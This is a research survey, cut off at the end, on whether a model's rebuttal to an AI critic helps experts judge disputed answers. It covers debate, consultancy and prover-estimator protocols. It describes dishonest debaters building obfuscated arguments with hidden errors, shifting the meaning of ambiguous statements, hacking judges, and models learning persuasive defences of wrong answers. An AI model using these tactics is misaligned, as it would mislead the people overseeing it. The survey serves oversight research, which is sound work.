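# Showing experts a model's reply to its critic as an aid to settling disputes

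## The dispute, the reply, and what a fair test compares

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people struggle to check, either because checking takes too long or because they lack knowledge the system has. One remedy is to have a second AI system look for faults in the first one's answer. The second system sometimes reports faults that are not there, so some procedures also let the first system reply to the criticism before a person decides who is right. Many experiments have studied AI critics and debates between AI systems, but few have tested whether this reply helps the person decide.

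In a hypothetical case, a company asks a model for a function that averages a list of sensor readings, and the model submits ten lines of code. A second model reviews the code and objects that it crashes on an empty list, because it divides by the number of readings, which is then zero. The first model replies that the specification excludes empty lists, since an earlier stage of the program discards them. An engineer has ten minutes to decide whether to accept the code.

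The critic is right that the code crashes on an empty list, but the code may still be correct if the specification is as the reply describes it. A criticism can be true even when the answer is acceptable, and studies differ in which of the two they ask people to judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) treats judging a critique's validity as a separate task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge rules only on the final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Below, "accuracy" means accuracy in judging the answer.

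### Why the dispute reaches an expert

Sending every output to an engineer is impractical. In *GDPval*, a test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people in the relevant occupations to compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so an expert's judgment can still be wrong after an hour's work.

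Disagreement between automated systems, or between a system and an earlier reviewer, is one easy way to choose what the expert looks at. In *CARF* (2026), a study of screening scientific articles, one expert had sorted each article, and a model then sorted the same articles from title and abstract without seeing the expert's decision. The two agreed on 3,139 articles and disagreed on 2,104, which went forward for adjudication. The disagreements exposed 11 of the 14 labelling errors that the researchers already knew about. This was a small check, and it does not show how many of the 2,104 flagged articles contained a real error. If most did not, sending two in five articles back to experts has not saved them much work.

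He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, put a number on disagreement. They had six models label utterances from tutoring sessions and computed, for each utterance,

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where p is the share of models choosing a given label, the sum runs over the labels, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all agree and 1 when all differ; an even split of six models between two labels gives about 0.39. With one producer and one critic the score can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot rank disputes by difficulty. Nor does a high score show which label is wrong.

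Another objection to using disagreement as the trigger is that it ignores whether settling the disagreement would change anything that matters, as *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out. If the sensor program is a throwaway script that will never receive an empty list, the engineer gains nothing by spending ten minutes on the dispute, even if the two models flatly contradict each other.

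### The parties and the procedures

The *producer* is the model or person whose answer is in dispute. The *critic* examines that answer and argues for or against it, and the *adjudicator* settles the dispute. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) call the producer a "proposer" in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) call the producer and critic "Alice" and "Bob".

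A *rebuttal* is the producer's reply to the criticism. A *critique of a critique* is an assessment of the criticism by anyone, including the producer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, define it as a step that takes a question, two candidate responses and two critiques of them, and produces an analysis and a final answer. In their human experiments, the person who writes the critique of the critiques therefore also decides the final answer. In the sensor case, a third model might check the specification and report that it does exclude empty lists. The engineer would learn the same fact as from the rebuttal, but from a model that isn't defending its own code.

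*Debate* is a procedure in which two AI systems argue before an adjudicator, in one or more rounds. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a means of oversight, based partly on an argument from complexity theory. Experimenters have since implemented it in several ways. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the two debaters (people, in the main experiment) defend assigned answers, one right and one wrong. Elasky and colleagues have the producer defend its own answer and allow the critic to agree, which leaves no dispute for a rebuttal to address.

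In *consultancy*, the comparison procedure, only one AI argues and there is no critic. Michael and colleagues introduced it, with human consultants as well as AI ones, to find out what an opponent adds. A coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, and the judge can ask questions. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings, in which a model may learn to sound right to raters who cannot tell whether it is. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also ran *open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks its own side, to see whether a model that believes a wrong answer can persuade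 a weaker judge to accept it.

### A ladder of what the adjudicator sees

These procedures can be ordered by how much of the exchange the adjudicator sees. The engineer could see the code alone, the code and the objection about empty lists, or both of these and the reply about the specification. The critic could then answer the reply, and the exchange could continue for any number of rounds.

| The adjudicator sees | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Elasky and colleagues | What the added text tests |
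|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "A" | Openings-only consultancy | (starting point) |
| Answer and critique | "AB" | Openings-only debate | The value of a critic |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | "ABA" | No exact counterpart | The value of a rebuttal |
| Further rounds | None | Full debate | The value of continued argument |

A test measures the value of a rebuttal only if it compares judging with the answer and critique to judging with the answer, critique and rebuttal. The comparison experimenters report most often, debate against consultancy, does not do this. Only debate includes a critic, so a win for debate may come entirely from the critic's first objection. If the engineer had ruled better after a full exchange than after a speech by the producer alone, the improvement might have come from the sentence about dividing by zero.

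Two designs come closer. Elasky and colleagues remove every speech after the opening positions, which they say isolates "the value of rebuttals". But their full debate includes later speeches from both sides, so the difference between the two versions reflects the critic's second attempt as well as the producer's reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses a *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's. The difference between its results and those of debate measures the value of refutation, but again for both sides at once.

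The "ABA" procedure adds only the producer's reply. But Kenton and colleagues use their procedures to train models, and a producer trained under "ABA" may write different answers from one trained under "AB", and may face different critiques. That comparison bears on how to train a model, which is a broader question than the engineer's.

To test whether the reply helps, an experimenter would collect disputes whose right answers are known, hold the answer and the critique fixed in each, and choose at random which adjudicators also read the reply. The other adjudicators need comparable extra text, since any second opinion might help. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limit so that judges could read as much per round in consultancy as in debate. Wen and colleagues matched the amount of work. A critique of critiques requires two responses and two critiques, which makes about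 five pieces of work in total, so they compared it with a majority vote among five direct responses. For replies, the natural control is a second independent critique, or a third party's critique of the critique, at the same length as the reply. If either helped adjudicators as much as the reply did, there would be no reason to hear from the model that produced the answer in particular.

The prospect of a reply may make a critic's objections more careful, but an experiment with fixed critiques cannot detect this effect.

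Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an option outside the ladder in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that start from different answers can concede to each other, or narrow their disagreement to a single disputed premise, before a weaker model judges. In the sensor case, the producer would be free to add a check for empty lists and drop the argument. The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes both models argue in good faith.

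### How to score a ruling

Accuracy is the share of rulings that are right. A ruling can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* is a ruling that a wrong answer is right, as when the engineer believes the reply although the specification permits empty lists, and the program crashes in use. A *false rejection* is a ruling that a right answer is wrong, as when the engineer sees the crash, stops reading and sends back good code.

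Accuracy alone can mislead, because an adjudicator who accepts every answer without reading it scores 70% if 70% of the answers are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for acceptance and rejection. Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are correct with the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. The adjudicator who accepts everything gets 0.82 for acceptance and zero for rejection, an average of 0.41. They also argue that when rulings are used to train a model, false acceptance is worse than false rejection, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds a reward. The balance may differ in other uses. Because a producer writes its rebuttal to defend the answer, rebuttals would probably push rulings toward acceptance. A trial that reported accuracy without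 the two error rates would not show whether a drop in false rejections came with a rise in false acceptances.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) separate people's accuracy on items the model got wrong (q₀) from their accuracy on items it got right (q₁). This split applies directly when the task is to accept or reject the model's answer, where 1 − q₀ is the rate of false acceptance and 1 − q₁ the rate of false rejection. In their data, the accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with one kind of AI help, while accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They do not interpret the difference between conditions as a causal effect, but it shows how average accuracy can improve while people catch fewer of the model's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) makes a similar distinction and reports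 that debate reduced over-reliance on AI but increased under-reliance.

Time can enter as a result or as a limit. Wen and colleagues recorded minutes per question, with a cap of twenty. Michael and colleagues put a price on it instead, scoring each judge by

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and t the number of times the judge asked for another round. Moving from 80% to 85% on the right answer gains about 0.09 and so repays one more round; moving from 80% to 82% does not. For an engineer with a fixed ten minutes there is no such choice, and every minute spent on the reply is a minute not spent running the code.

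The same formula rewards judges for reporting their confidence honestly, since a judge who gives the right answer a probability of 1% scores below −6. A judge's confidence is *calibrated* when rulings made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) treats calibration as an outcome alongside accuracy. Calibration matters for disputes because an expert who knows when to be unsure can ask for more time or pass the case on.

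### Experts, laypeople and weaker models

The engineer can open the specification, but much of the research uses a *hidden-text task*, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used short stories, and their judges saw only the passages that debaters chose to quote. A rebuttal in such a task may be the only way for the judge to see a decisive line of text, so it is more useful than it would be to someone with the document open. Kenton and colleagues object in their 2024 paper that the gap between people and very capable systems will also involve reasoning and knowledge, and that withholding a text doesn't imitate either.

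Laypeople may lack the knowledge to judge a dispute even when they can see all the material. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited non-experts to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Such a person could read the clause about empty lists and still not know whether the earlier stage of the program enforces it. An expert might know at once, but might also have noticed both the crash and the clause unaided, in which case the critique and reply would add little.

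Weaker models are cheap, and many experimenters use them in place of human judges, but these models have biases of their own. Before Arnesen and colleagues retrained their GPT-4-Turbo judge on human judgments, it sided with the lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the cases. In their 2024 paper, Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training prepares models to answer questions but does little to prepare them to judge debates. A fixed model judge is also open to *judge hacking*, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. People have exploitable weaknesses too, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same as a model's.

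Carro and colleagues had laypeople and weaker models judge debates on the same topics. The laypeople became more accurate, but the models showed no consistent gain. Unless the researchers had planted a mistaken belief, the stronger of the judge models usually had the right answer before reading any argument, while most of the laypeople did not. In that respect, an expert may be more like the model than like the laypeople.

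## Why a reply could help, and when it would mislead

The theoretical case for a reply starts from the fact that people can often check work they could not have done themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this idea in steps. An engineer who could not have written a program may be able to tell whether it works. If the program is too complicated for that, the engineer may be able to judge a specific fault that a critic points out. If the alleged fault is also hard to judge, a reply explaining why the criticism is wrong may be easier to check. In the sensor case, showing that ten lines of code are right for every possible list takes some thought. Confirming that they crash on an empty list takes less, and finding the clause that rules out empty lists may take a minute.

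"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute now depends on one fact about passports, so the traveller doesn't have to compare beaches and temperatures. But a traveller who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have wrongly chosen Alaska. In the full procedure, the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A procedure that allows exactly one reply may end too early.

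### What each turn adds in theory

To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer procedure H that must run in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They ask which yes-or-no questions H can settle when it also reads the debaters' statements. In the table, q is the question, x the producer's answer, y the critique and z the rebuttal; ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

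| The judge sees | The claim is true when | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| An answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An answer and a critique | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| An answer, a critique and a rebuttal | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | PSPACE |

When the producer can reply to the critic, it needs an answer that it can defend to the judge's satisfaction against any objection the critic raises. Complexity theorists generally believe that each added turn enlarges the class of problems that can be settled this way, but nobody has proved it.

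PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves, and counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after twenty rounds they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime. The judge then has to do some arithmetic and check one number instead of a million. With a single reply, the judge would still have hundreds of thousands of numbers to check. The PSPACE result therefore supports long exchanges, while a procedure with one rebuttal can settle only problems in Σ₃P.

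All of this assumes optimal play, meaning that each side always makes the statement that gives it the best chance of winning against an opponent doing the same. The proof doesn't limit the computing power either side may use to find that statement, so the critic finds any fault that exists, and the producer finds any good reply that exists. It also assumes that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies. In practice, debate depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

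### How convincing a reply may be for a wrong answer

Real critics miss faults and report imaginary ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. A critic objects to 240 of the wrong answers and to 210 of the right ones, so 450 answers are in dispute. The critic doesn't challenge the other 60 wrong answers, so a reply can't help catch them. An adjudicator who always sides with the critic rules correctly in 240 of the 450 disputes, or 53.3%.

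Suppose the adjudicator accepts the answer whenever the producer's reply is convincing. The reply is convincing in 90% of the disputes where the answer is right, which gives 189 correct acceptances. Whether the reply helps overall depends on how often it is also convincing when the answer is wrong.

| Adjudicator's rule | Correct rulings | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the critic | 240 (53.3%) | 0 | 210 |
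| Follow a reply that convinces for 50% of wrong answers | 309 (68.7%) | 120 | 21 |
| Follow a reply that convinces for 78.75% of wrong answers | 240 (53.3%) | 189 | 21 |
| Follow a reply that convinces for 90% of wrong answers | 213 (47.3%) | 216 | 21 |

The break-even rate in the third row is the rate at which the two policies give the same number of correct rulings. If b is the share of wrong answers for which the reply convinces the expert, following the reply gives 189 + 240(1 − b) correct rulings. The other policy gives 240, so the two are equal when b = 189/240 = 78.75%.

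More generally, suppose the reply convinces the expert for a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. Following the reply beats always siding with the critic when 210a > 240b, so b must be less than 87.5% of a. If the two rates are equal, the number of correct rulings is 240 − 30a, which is never more than the 240 from always siding with the critic. Such a reply wouldn't help with a different mix of disputes either, because if most disputed answers were right, always siding with the producer would do at least as well as following it. A reply helps only if a convincing one is harder to write for a wrong answer than for a right one. That may not hold, since models trained to persuade a judge do learn to write persuasive replies for wrong answers.

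Accuracy also counts false rejections and false acceptances equally. The reply in the second row removes 189 false rejections and adds 120 false acceptances. If a false acceptance is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false rejection, the adjudicator would do better to side with the critic every time, despite the lower accuracy.

Always siding with the critic is also a low standard to beat. If engineers who read only the answer and the critique ruled correctly in 75% of disputes, a reply with the 90% and 50% rates would lower their accuracy. To avoid that, it would have to convince them of no more than about 38% of the wrong answers.

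The order of speaking can also mislead. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* describes unstable debates, in which each new argument surprises the judge so much that the judge sides with whoever spoke last. In a procedure that ends with the rebuttal, the producer always speaks last, so such a judge would accept every disputed answer and be right in 46.7% of the disputes above. More rounds may not fix this, because a dishonest debater can keep raising complications until the judge loses patience and falls back on a first impression.

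A producer can also use the reply to change what the answer meant. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters in debates between people made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy, which works especially well with AI systems, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since. In the sensor case, the critic could ask the saved copy whether the function may receive an empty list. If the copy answers yes, the producer's later appeal to the specification looks like an excuse.

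### When a reply saves time

Suppose an engineer needs three minutes to read a reply, and a reply that settles the dispute saves twenty minutes of checking. Reading all 450 replies takes 1,350 minutes, so the replies have to settle at least 15% of the disputes (67.5 of 450) to save as much time as they take to read. This calculation counts every skipped check as time saved, including checks that would have exposed a wrong answer, so a very persuasive producer could save a great deal of time and still do harm.

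The producer can spare the engineer the check by conceding. If it agrees that the specification permits empty lists and adds a line to handle them, the engineer only has to read the new line. But the producer may also concede to a false objection and abandon a correct answer.

A reply can also reduce the dispute to one point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large set of code changes. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the producer traces the function through that input to show that the value is right. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The producer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the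 rest of the code. Reaching that point took two replies and three criticisms. If the exchange had ended at the first reply, the person would have had a trace to read, with the library call as one step among many.

The producer can also supply a test. In the sensor case, it might give the engineer a short script that sends an empty list through the earlier stage of the program and shows whether the list reaches the averaging function. The result doesn't depend on how well the producer argues, but the producer may have chosen a test that the code was bound to pass.

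In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how far this saving could go if the debaters had unlimited computing power. They define *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate transcript together, to rule correctly. Much of the saving comes from a technique they call cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, and the judge checks only that step.

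For a computation by a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Of these, log₂ s bits identify the gate the critic has pointed to, and the other three give the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits. More generally, the main theorem is that a judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, exactly when the problem belongs to PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length. So in principle, the judge needs to read very little to decide any problem that debate can settle efficiently.

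But the number of bits a judge reads is a poor guide to how many minutes an expert will need. The judge in the proof already knows how the circuit fits together and reads three values without error. An engineer may need most of the twenty minutes to learn enough about an unfamiliar program to understand the disputed line. The transcript may also be enormous, even though the judge reads little of it.

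In the circuit result, the critic speaks last. The producer has already written out every step, so once the critic points to one, the judge can check it directly and does not need a reply. Models usually leave out some of the working in their answers, so a reply helps by supplying the part the critic has challenged.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A reply no longer saves the expert work if the critic cannot find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

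Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a very large number built to be hard to factor. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a value X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so there are none at all. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. They don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could see that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by the physics questions, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying and saw no way to tell those arguments from honest ones.

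A dishonest debater can build a misleading argument without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many repetitions, either the answer is right or the argument contains several false claims that nobody has identified.

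Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the engineer has time to check ten at random. The engineer will find the false step 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, all ten steps will be correct, just as they would be if the whole argument were sound. The producer also gives the same reply whether or not the argument is sound, that every step is very probably right and the critic has not shown otherwise. Such a reply convinces about equally often for right and wrong answers, and the worked example shows that following it is no better than ignoring it.

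Honest arguments can have the same structure. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments. The arguments already had about 30 steps, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident of a step to favour the honest side. They concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, the problems for which a judge using random numbers can check a single written proof. MA is close to NP, whose row in the table includes neither a critique nor a rebuttal.

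They also attribute part of the difficulty to the gap between experts and laypeople. Experts can be justifiably confident of many things without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. An adjudicator who shares the producer's concepts can accept a shorter argument, with fewer places where an error could go unnoticed, so obfuscation should be less of a problem for an expert than for a layperson.

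### Making the producer find the critic's mistake

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, changes who has to locate the flaw. In earlier forms of debate the critic had to choose which step to attack. Here the procedure runs as follows:

1. The producer (the "prover") breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The critic (the "estimator") gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
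3. The producer picks one of these probabilities and states whether it is too high, too low or correct.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge checks after each round whether the critic's probabilities for the new subclaims fit the probability it gave earlier to the claim above them. If they don't, the producer gains points if it named the direction of the mismatch correctly and loses points if it didn't. The points at stake more than double each round, so one success outweighs all earlier losses.

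A critic that suspects an error but can't find it can now express that uncertainty in its probabilities. If the producer can't find the error either, its guesses about which way the critic is mistaken are no better than chance, so on average it gains almost nothing. The producer earns no points for a vague assurance that every step is probably fine, because its reply has to name a particular mistake in the criticism.

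The proofs show that a producer with a right answer can win against any critic if it can give a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. They also show that an honest critic can win on average against a dishonest producer, using a comparable amount of computation, even when the argument is unstable. Three later co-authors found and corrected an error in the first published proof's definition of stability.

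The stability requirement excludes many good arguments. If ten steps must all hold and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 35% chance. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask for arguments where a critic who gives each subclaim a 90% chance should give the main claim a higher one, perhaps 95%. Such arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the claim. The protocol rejects a right answer if only a delicate argument supports it, so it guards against false acceptances but produces more false rejections.

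In a comment on that post, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not do that. Irving agreed, and added in the same discussion that the guarantee requires the critic to have the same knowledge as the producer and fails if the producer is a stronger or very different model. This matters for anyone who hopes to use a cheaper model as the critic.

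*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since improved the protocol. The critic may either dispute a subclaim or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the producer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the producer has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error, and about a 94% chance after ten picks. If the producer instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find that error. Under the new rules, the critic can win by pointing out this sensitivity.

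In this version, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question and not only on average. It covers the same class of problems as the earlier protocol, so delicate correct answers still lose. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box with no known inner structure.

Models may also fail to learn the strategies recommended in such proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing inaccurate ones. Both roles began as copies of the same small Llama model, and stronger models acted as the final judge.

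The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and training hardly changed its behaviour. The prover's subclaims often strayed from the claims they were supposed to support, which undermined the stability assumption, and the final judge's verdicts were a noisy source of reward. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better than the original 1-billion-parameter version.

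Guan and Hou think these failures are structural and not just a matter of scale, but they do not think the failures refute the framework. Their evidence for the structural claim is thin. All the models were small by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and the largest model trained for only 120 iterations. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment did not test whether the incentives reward honesty. It also did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, which the protocol was designed to address.

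Earlier experiments may also have missed the problem. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that follow-up studies of scalable oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes agreed, and asked for experiments testing whether well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each case reach the right answer very reliably. That is a harder test than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

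## Human evaluators given critiques, then critiques of critiques

In the simplest form of AI assistance, a person judges an answer after reading a model's objections to it, but sees no defence of the answer. Saunders and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2022 by training a model to criticise summaries and checking whether its criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

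The evaluators were paid labellers. Each received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary that answered the question. Their task was to write as many different criticisms of the summary as possible while reading only as much of the passage as necessary. Some evaluators worked alone. Others also saw up to eight criticisms from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

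Evaluators may report more flaws because they believe false objections, so a longer list is weak evidence that critiques help. The researchers therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and record the flaw. The model's critiques helped evaluators find the planted flaw, raising the rate from 27% to 45%, though evaluators with critiques still missed it more than half the time. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the gap is about two and a half times its own standard error.

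The people who had written the misleading summaries then marked which of the evaluators' criticisms were valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without, but assisted evaluators made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39. So a critic that helps people also leaves more false objections for a reply to correct. The writers' marks separated true objections from false ones, as an honest reply would, but no evaluator saw them.

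Assisted evaluators did see a rudimentary critique of each critique. The model scored its own critiques for how likely they were to be valid and helpful, and the evaluators saw them ranked by score, with the scores shown. Because all the assisted evaluators saw the scores, the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the critiques. Saunders and colleagues mention training "critiquers of critiquers" as a possible next step.

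The theoretical case for a reply assumes that each new statement is easier to judge than the one before it, but one result from this study does not support that assumption. When two labellers compared the same pair of summaries, they agreed on the better one about 75% of the time, and they agreed about as often when they compared two criticisms. Agreement is only a rough sign of how easy a judgment is, but labellers would probably have agreed more about criticisms if those were much easier to judge.

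The criticisms didn't save time either. Assisted evaluators took slightly longer, because they wrote more. The task took about ten minutes at most, so there was little time to save.

The model's critiques also made evaluators harsher. On summaries written by the model, evaluators working alone found something to criticise in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, they found something in 78% of cases and gave an average of 4.9. These summaries had no planted flaw, so nobody knows how much of the harshness was deserved. The researchers warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

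### Real bugs and invented ones

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) moved from summaries to code, with a more capable critic and reviewers who were closer to experts. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review.

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the inserted bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT then reviewed the altered code. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained on people's ratings of critiques. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique then compared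 four critiques of the same program. They judged whether each one caught the known bug, and whether it reported nonexistent bugs or made trivial complaints.

Both AI critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. But the AI critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call its rate quite high.

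Some contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could keep, edit or delete its comments. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than those of the unaided contractors. So some bad objections survived a check by experienced programmers who could run the code. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the people who rate ChatGPT's answers sometimes label them wrongly after seeing invented bugs. When this leads them to reject good code, the model's reply to the critique could prevent the mistake. OpenAI doesn't say how often raters make these mistakes.

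How much a reply has to correct depends on how aggressively the critic looks for faults. McAleese and colleagues found that critics which invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the true one. They built a search procedure to control this balance. The critic writes many candidate critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

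quality score + λ × number of passages criticised,

where the quality score comes from a model trained to predict human ratings, and λ is a number that the user sets. A larger λ produces longer critiques that catch more bugs and invent more. The researchers did not know which setting would serve human raters best. If replies exposed invented bugs cheaply, a larger λ would become affordable, and evaluators could benefit from replies even on bugs that no reply discusses. Nobody in this study wrote replies, so it leaves that possibility untested.

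The same team ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Selection may explain some of the gap, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to.

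The other 76% of those objections took up a contractor's time and led to no substantial change. Some were presumably false, some trivial, and some may have been right but unconvincing. A good reply from the model could have shortened many of these reviews. But the model would also have replied in the 24% of cases where the contractor confirmed a serious problem, and there it would have been defending an answer that had already satisfied one person.

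A reply adds little when a criticism is easy to check. In one of OpenAI's examples, a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir" checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT's criticism is that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which an engineer can confirm in a minute by trying "/safedir2". A reply may be more useful for the sensor program, because the critic's objection depends on what an earlier stage of the software does, and the critic may not have seen that stage.

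Giving the critic more access is therefore an alternative to asking for a reply. In a later post about the code reviewer it trained alongside its Codex models, OpenAI reports that letting the reviewer search the whole code base and run programs helped it catch more real problems and raise fewer false ones. A critic with that access could have checked, before objecting, whether the earlier stage discards empty lists, which would have left the engineer one fewer dispute to settle.

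### Right verdicts that rest on the wrong flaw

Most studies of oversight record only whether the evaluator's verdict was right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also recorded whether the evaluator had found the real error. Its test sets contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones.

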